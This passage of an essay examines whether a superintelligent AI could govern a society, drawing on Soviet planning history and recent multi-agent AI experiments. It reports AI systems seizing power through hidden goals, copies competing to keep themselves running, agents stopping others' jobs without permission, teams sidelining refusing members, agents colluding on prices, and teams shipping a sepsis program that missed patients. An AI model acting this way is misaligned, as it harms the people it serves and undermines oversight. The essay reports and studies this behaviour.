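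AI could also solve Williamson's problem. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), imagines replacing all of Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive. He expects almost no miscommunication between copies and no employees pursuing aims other than the company's. If copies passed on 99.9% of each instruction, an order would keep 99.3% of its content after seven handovers, compared with 48% for Williamson's managers. Patel gives a 25% chance that his picture is roughly right.

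*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) argues that democracy depends on a balance in which no single person or group can do too much damage, and that whoever controlled an artificial superintelligence could defeat everyone else. This would be true even if the AI did exactly what its controllers wanted, and whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it. The essay allows for exceptions if AI advances slowly while many people control it, or if the superintelligence itself protects people's rights. One reader objects that there may be many superintelligences, which might limit one another.

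If machines can do all the necessary work and one ruler controls them, the old argument from consent fails, because the ruler could do without anyone who refused to obey.

### Would copies stay loyal?

A human ruler with an AI workforce would still depend on others, because AI systems would gather the information and carry out the orders. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms too. It also warns that AIs with hidden goals might help someone take power and later take it for themselves.

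An AI ruler served by its own copies seems safer from betrayal, but copies with the same goal can still conflict. They want the same outcome if the goal is for the city to have clean water, but if each copy wants *itself* to keep running, they will compete for the same computers.

Copies can also diverge. Patel expects them to specialise, so one might spend a year running hospitals while another runs flour mills. If the ruler judges the first by how many patients recover and the second by how much flour it makes, each may start to exaggerate its need for electricity, much as Soviet ministries did with steel. The ruler could merge the copies regularly or reset them, but it would lose some of what they had learned separately, or have to decide which of them was right.

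AI copies that remain identical may fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 human officers has a 1% chance of refusing an order, independently of the others. About ten will refuse, and the ruler can replace them. If 1,000 identical AIs have the same 1% chance because of a shared flaw, usually none will refuse, but one time in a hundred they all will. Sudden collapse would therefore be less likely than small failures, but much harder for the ruler to survive.

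A reader of the essay on liberal democracy suggests that a superintelligence running as many copies might be more like a civilisation than a person, and wonders how it would make decisions. Copies of one AI would probably agree more than people do, and might settle most disputes quickly. But copying doesn't solve the problem of trust, even in Patel's company, where shareholders would know almost nothing about what the AIs were doing. Citizens under an AI government would be in the same position.

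### Making people easier to govern

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that rulers simplify societies to govern them, and he called the result *legibility*. States imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and uniform property records, partly so that officials could tax and conscript people they had never met.

In his best-known example, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which were easier to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well. But the foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and insects that kept the soil healthy, and Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20% to 30% after two or three generations.

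An observing ruler might avoid this mistake. The foresters counted only timber because they couldn't measure everything else, whereas an AI could keep a record of every tree and beetle. It could do the same for people if they let it, but Drago and Laine, who cite Scott, point out that people have repeatedly resisted rulers' attempts to make them legible because doing so would take power away from them.

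But rulers also simplify societies to control them, and they would still have that reason if they had better sensors. Scott thought the Soviet state had gained control this way when it replaced millions of small farms with large ones that it could monitor and take grain from, although the new farms were poor at growing food. An AI that understood every small farm perfectly might still find it easier to give orders to a few large ones.

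### Stopping things and making them happen

Closing a bakery is easier than running a good one. Suppose baking requires 20 things to go right, such as the flour arriving and the oven heating, and each goes right 98% of the time. All 20 will go right on only about 67% of days. Someone who wants to stop the baking has to prevent only one of them. Drago and Laine similarly argue that someone could take over the world without being able to run it well, just as many governments control their territory but badly mismanage it. Arendt wrote that violence can destroy power but is "utterly incapable of creating it".

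The difference can disappear when a ruler wants to prevent something everywhere. To stop home baking, the AI would have to watch every kitchen. If each of a million people had a 1 in 100,000 chance of baking without the AI noticing, about ten of them would do so. The same failure rate would matter far more if people were making viruses instead of bread. The simplest way to be certain of preventing something is to confine everyone, which also stops many harmless activities.

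Some good outcomes don't need people's cooperation either. A ruler with enough machines could bake bread, clean the water and build flats even if every worker in the city refused to help. These are large benefits, and no previous ruler could have provided them without workers.

Machines help less when part of the goal is that people choose to do something. An AI could order 300 residents to attend a choir rehearsal, but it couldn't make them enjoy singing. It could make neighbours visit a lonely man every Sunday, but the visits might not comfort him if he knew they were forced. The AI can offer a hall, free evenings and introductions, but the residents decide whether to form a choir.

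### Is the limit only a matter of definition?

A controlling ruler could overcome this difficulty by making people want to sing. Its orders would then always succeed, but it would no longer be governing independent agents. This may support critics of rule by AI only in a trivial sense. If "independent" just means "beyond anyone's control", then by definition no ruler can control independent people, however intelligent it is.

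To test the claim, we need to measure independence separately from the ruler's success. We could ask, for example, whether people can refuse a job, start a business without permission or criticise the ruler safely. The claim would then be that taking these freedoms away makes life worse by standards that people accepted beforehand. Soviet farming fits this claim because the number of cattle nearly halved as the state took control. But Soviet planners needed peasants to do the farming, so the example may not apply to a ruler with robot farms.

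The claim may therefore be false for food or clean water under a superintelligence. For inventions and new kinds of product, it depends on whether machines can make the discoveries that free people would. A ruler that fixed every choice could not, by definition, give people a life in which they make their own decisions, even if it gave them everything else. That limit still matters, because many people want such a life.

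A ruler could instead prevent only serious violence, as Bostrom's subtle enforcer would. People would then be less secure in their freedom than Pettit would like, and the ruler would have to accept cities it hadn't chosen.

It is also not always clear when someone has stopped being independent. Persuasion lies somewhere between giving people true information, which leaves their choices to them, and rewiring their brains, which doesn't. One reader of the essay on liberal democracy thinks a superintelligence could easily manipulate public opinion to get any political result without breaking the law. Another replies that it might be easier to persuade people of things they would approve of on reflection than of just anything. If so, people would keep some influence over even a very persuasive ruler, though they might find it hard to tell how much.

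## What countries, simulations and AI experiments show

No superintelligence has governed a society, so the available evidence comes from human planners, simulated economies and groups of today's AI systems. A ruler needs a goal, facts, predictions of how people will react and a way to get its orders carried out. Each study tests some of these and assumes the ruler has the rest.

### How the Soviet economy grew and slowed

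*The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) gives these average yearly changes, in per cent. The table leaves out the 1940s because of the war.

| | 1928–40 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Capital | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Productivity | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

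Allen thinks the Soviet Union was arguably the world's second most successful economy between 1928 and 1970, after Japan. Planners moved underemployed farm workers into factories and used much of the country's steel and machinery to make more steel and machinery. He simulated how much capital the country would have built up outside farming by 1939 under different policies. With the investment pattern of the 1920s and firms that hired only workers whose output covered their wages, the total is 163 billion roubles. Investing in heavy industry raises it to 259 billion, and giving factories output targets and the credit to meet them raises it to 318 billion. Forcing peasants into collective farms adds only another 8%, although this policy probably caused the most avoidable deaths.

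By the 1970s the Soviet Union had no spare labour left. The planners spent heavily on refitting old factories and on mines and oil fields in Siberia. Adding capacity to an old steelworks cost 55% more than building a new one on an empty site. Between 1975 and 1985, capital in coal mining grew by 62% and the workforce by 25%, but output rose by only 4%. Allen concludes that managers carried out the plans and that the plans themselves were the problem.

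His own evidence suggests that the planners also lacked facts. They couldn't tell how much capacity a refit had added or how many workers a refitted factory needed, so managers used the money to stockpile extra capacity and workers. Most farms, homes and factories had no energy meters. A ruler that could observe these things would have had much less trouble with either problem.

Economists still disagree about why Soviet growth slowed and when. Easterly and Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. They thought machines were unusually poor substitutes for workers there, so extra machines soon added little. Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, later found a simple error in their study and reported that correcting it changed the results substantially. Allen also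 doubts their explanation, because Japan invested on a similar scale without the same result. Between 1950 and 1989, output per head rose from $2,834 to $7,078 in the Soviet Union and from $1,873 to $17,757 in Japan. The slowdown may also have started earlier than Allen thinks. Vinokurov and Guryanov (2025), in *Macroeconomic consequences of Khrushchev's economic reforms*, date the break from the long-term trend to 1963.

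Harrison (2017), in *The Soviet Economy, 1917-1991*, is less impressed by the early growth. Russia's output per head equalled the world average in 1913. It was 40% to 50% above the average for much of the Cold War, but fell back when the Soviet Union collapsed and equalled the average again in 2008.

Soviet planners did well when they already knew what to do. The life expectancy of newborn boys in Russia rose from under 30 years in 1897 to over 60 in 1959, as the state applied known methods such as clean water and infection control. But a 40-year-old man in 1989 could expect to live no longer than a man of the same age a century earlier. Helping him would have taken newer medicine and a healthier way of life, which depends partly on what a person chooses to eat, drink and smoke.

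### Planning for war

The Soviet Union's performance in the Second World War is the best historical case for central direction. In 1941 it suffered huge defeats and millions of its people went over to the enemy, but its command economy later supplied its army better than Germany supplied its own. Imperial Russia had collapsed under a lesser challenge in the previous war. Lange observed that every society directed its economy towards a few priorities in wartime, and he called Soviet socialism a "war economy".

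War makes a planner's job easier. Almost everyone agrees that tanks matter more than sofas, and the planner needs enormous numbers of a few standard products, so it hardly needs a complete scale of values. People also accept orders that they would resist in peacetime, out of patriotism or fear. Even so, the Soviet tank factory in Cheliabinsk lied about its output. The Soviet victory is good evidence that a planner can succeed when the goal is simple and shared, and a superintelligence might do very well in a similar emergency, such as a pandemic. Planning gets harder again after the emergency, when people go back to wanting different things.

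Harrison thinks the Soviet economy succeeded by the standard its leaders cared about, national power. On one index of such power, the country rose from third place in 1913 to second after the war, and overtook the United States around 1970. But the index counts steel production and energy use, so wasting steel and fuel raises a country's score. According to Allen, in 1980 the Soviet Union used nearly twice as much energy per dollar of output as the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

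### The two Germanys, and what democracy adds

By the end of the 1980s, West Germans were far richer than East Germans and lived longer. But the division was an imperfect experiment in planning because the two sides already differed before it, as Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) show in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*. The border followed older state and provincial boundaries. In 1925, blue-collar workers made up about 36% of the labour force in the future West and 47% in the future East. In the December 1924 election, the Communist Party's share of the vote was nearly twice as large in the future East as in the future West. The war and the occupation also affected the two sides differently, and about a fifth of East Germans moved to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

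Some of these differences should have helped the East, which was more industrial than the West in 1925 and depended less on farming. If people left because of how the East was run, their loss was one of the system's effects. It is still impossible to say how much of the gap came from planning, because East Germany was also a dictatorship. Under Bostrom's singleton, there would be no separately governed country for people to move to or for economists to use as a comparison.

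To isolate the effect of dictatorship, economists have compared countries before and after they became democracies. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson found that becoming a democracy raised output per head by about 20% over the long run, after allowing for the slump that often comes just before a dictatorship falls. Markus Eberhardt objected in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (2022) that the size of the effect depends heavily on which countries and years the sample includes.

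Even if the 20% figure is right, it comes from comparing elected governments with ordinary autocrats, many of whom left their economies mostly to the market. It is therefore evidence about what rulers aim for when voters can remove them, and only weak evidence about planning. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that much of the gain seemed to come from more investment, schooling and health care. A well-meaning AI could provide those without an election, though people would have no way to remove it if it stopped.

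None of these countries had a planner like the one in this debate. Soviet officials had poor data and slow computers, and their leaders cared more about military strength than people's comfort. A superintelligence might have better data and kinder goals. But the historical record may also make planning look better than it is, because the Soviet Union existed alongside market economies. Allen's conclusion that many Soviet mines would have lost money at world prices depends on such prices existing. A planner in charge of the whole world would have no outside prices for comparison.

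### A planner and a market in the same simulation

A simulation can give a planner and a market the same starting conditions. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulates economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner sees demand with an average error of about 3% and uses Leontief's equation to work out how much each sector should make. In the market, firms respond to changing prices over ten rounds. A third system, an augmented market, has steadier prices and larger reserves. A scoring program adds up eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality and pollution, so lower scores are better.

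| Simulated economies | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training worlds | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Five further worlds | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| A hundred extra worlds | 0.1332 | 0.3326 | 0.2870 |

The planner had a lower average loss in each of these worlds. Fernández Salguero also used a program to search for disruptions, such as cyberattacks and corruption, that would make the planner do worse than the augmented market. The program found none.

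But Fernández Salguero warns that this doesn't show planning is better, because the design favours the planner. Only the planner uses the table of which sectors supply which others. In a representative world, 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7%) have no firm, and none can enter, however high the price. This is typical, since assigning 140 firms to 150 sectors at random leaves about 59 empty on average. The program also sets the planner's rights violations to zero, whatever it does.

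Another flaw is that Fernández Salguero's scoring program compares a planner's total output with what final users want, without subtracting what industry uses up. In the earlier example with electricity and metal goods, industry used up 45 of the 105 units of electricity, but the program would treat all 105 as available to households. The hundred extra worlds can't correct these flaws, because they all have them.

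The simulation shows that a planner can calculate a consistent plan from slightly inaccurate demand figures, but it leaves out most of the harder problems. The scoring program supplies the goal, the planner already knows how every sector makes its goods, and nobody invents anything or refuses an order. A separate test of lying sets the penalties so high that exaggerating brings no gain on average. Fernández Salguero suggests a fairer version in which firms must buy their inputs and can enter empty sectors, and the planner must wait for new factories to be built.

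### Policies that a machine learned

Researchers have also let AI learn policies by trial and error. In *The AI Economist*, released in 2020 and published in a journal in 2022, Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues simulated workers who gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The workers learned to earn more while another AI learned how to tax them. On a score that multiplies equality by productivity, the learned taxes did 16% better than a well-known formula from tax theory. The learned policy still scored higher when some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to pay less tax.

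This tested prediction, because the workers changed their behaviour in response to each tax. But the AI could try taxes on them as often as needed, which no government could do to its citizens. The researchers also chose the score used to judge the taxes, and the workers couldn't hide their income.

The AI company DeepMind instead let people's votes set the goal. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues gave groups of four people unequal amounts of money. Each person decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained an AI on simulated players that imitated real ones, to find the rule that would win the most votes. The rule it found paid people largely according to the share of their own money they contributed. When real people tried this rule and several designed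 by humans, a majority voted for the AI's.

People could reject the rule, and each of them still decided how much to give, so this AI was more like a lawmaker than a planner. Voting also gave the AI a goal without anyone measuring well-being. But a rule designed to win a majority can treat the minority badly, as when two people vote to split a third person's slice of cake.

In a related 2025 study, Koster and other colleagues had an AI share out a common resource among people who could return some of it or keep it all. The AI learned to temporarily give less to those who kept everything, and to give less to everyone when the pool ran low. In all these experiments, a few players follow rules they can't change, so nobody can emigrate, strike or bribe the AI's operators.

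### One AI for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether one AI serves a group better than several, using up to five recent models in 77 scenarios in which people had to share something scarce. Either one AI agent, the coordinator, served everybody, or each person had a separate agent that could message the others. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

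| What people shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing software before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, groups made a joint food order or booking, and one member of each group made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

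More messages would not have fixed everything. In 80% of the cases where separate Opus 5 agents at the clinic failed to get a timely appointment for an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Opus 5 agents did better there when they relied on shared patient notes instead of direct messages. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank others' jobs without permission. Runs in which this happened usually had higher total scores, even though some members of the group had reason to complain.

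Paliskara and colleagues also found ways to improve the separate agents without a single ruler, so these results support having one less strongly than they appear to. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking and following up raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In the software setting, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one, and better than the coordinator. The coordinators kept their original instructions, so the same advice might have helped them too.

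Putting one of the separate agents in charge hardly helped with joint orders and bookings. The researchers reran cases in which Opus 5 agents had ignored the special request. Simply trying again fixed 46% of them, and letting only one lead agent place the order fixed 47%. Requiring agents to read their messages before placing the order fixed 73%. But a leader did help with the computing budget, where somebody had to decide whose jobs mattered most. In groups of four and eight, Claude agents did better than the coordinator once they had a leader that ranked jobs by value.

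The experiments mainly test whether facts reach an agent that will act on them. They don't test whether users are honest, because the users follow a script and never learn that calling a job urgent gets it done sooner. The researchers also decided what counted as success. The groups had at most 52 agents, few enough for one coordinator to read every request.

### Nine copies on one team

A ruler that hands out work to copies of itself may find that they behave less ethically as a group than one copy would alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave business tasks with ethical risks to single AIs and to organisations made of copies of the same model. The organisations came closer to the business goals but behaved less ethically. Single AIs sometimes refused to write a harmful proposal. When an agent in an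 organisation refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. The organisations needed only enough willing members to continue, so these refusals fell short of the universal disobedience that La Boétie thought would bring down a tyrant.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, an AI had to build a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of the 28 cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Even a program that treated 27 of the 28 and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the AI had to choose between treating enough patients and staying within budget.

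In some runs a single AI did the whole job, and in others one copy split the work among eight more and managed them. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the program written by the team caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the one written by the single AI. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model is therefore not reliably safer in a team.

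Srinivasan and colleagues blame what psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members were less likely to test the finished program on patients' records, and less likely to fix a harm they noticed. Across all the models, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the gap on the news task less well.

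Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Patel expects copies of one AI to pass on instructions almost perfectly, but these copies knew both goals and still kept to their own parts of the job. A ruler made of copies would therefore have to decide which copy is responsible for what, as human organisations do.

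This test measures whether a ruler's own staff carry out its aims. The researchers treat a single AI's balance between lives and money as correct, so the test can't show whether those aims are right. It also used only versions of Claude.

### When groups do better

Groups of AIs can outperform single AIs when they share a goal and can check the result. The AI organisations that Shen and colleagues studied scored higher on business goals than single AIs did. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used many agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Neither case is much like a society, because the agents had no aims of their own.

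Small differences between agents can also help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete all eight of their jobs only if at least six agents asked for one resource and at least two asked for another. Identical agents may all make the same choice. When the researchers showed each agent a different random number, nine of the 24 groups in one set of runs finished every job. The numbers contained no useful information, but the agents could use them to make different choices. A planner made of identical copies might need to introduce differences between them on purpose.

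Replacing a planner with many AI agents doesn't guarantee that they will compete. Trivedi and colleagues cite a study in which pricing programs learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating with one another. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes another study, in which AI agents divided up markets among themselves without being told to.

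Lee and colleagues argue that nobody has yet built a true society of AI agents. They say it would need members with their own objectives, shared rules and freedom to decide for themselves, and enough of them interacting for long enough to produce patterns not visible in any single member. Srinivasan's teams lack separate objectives, while Paliskara's agents have them but meet in small groups for a single task. None of these experiments gave people months to learn how to exaggerate their needs, get around the rules or leave.
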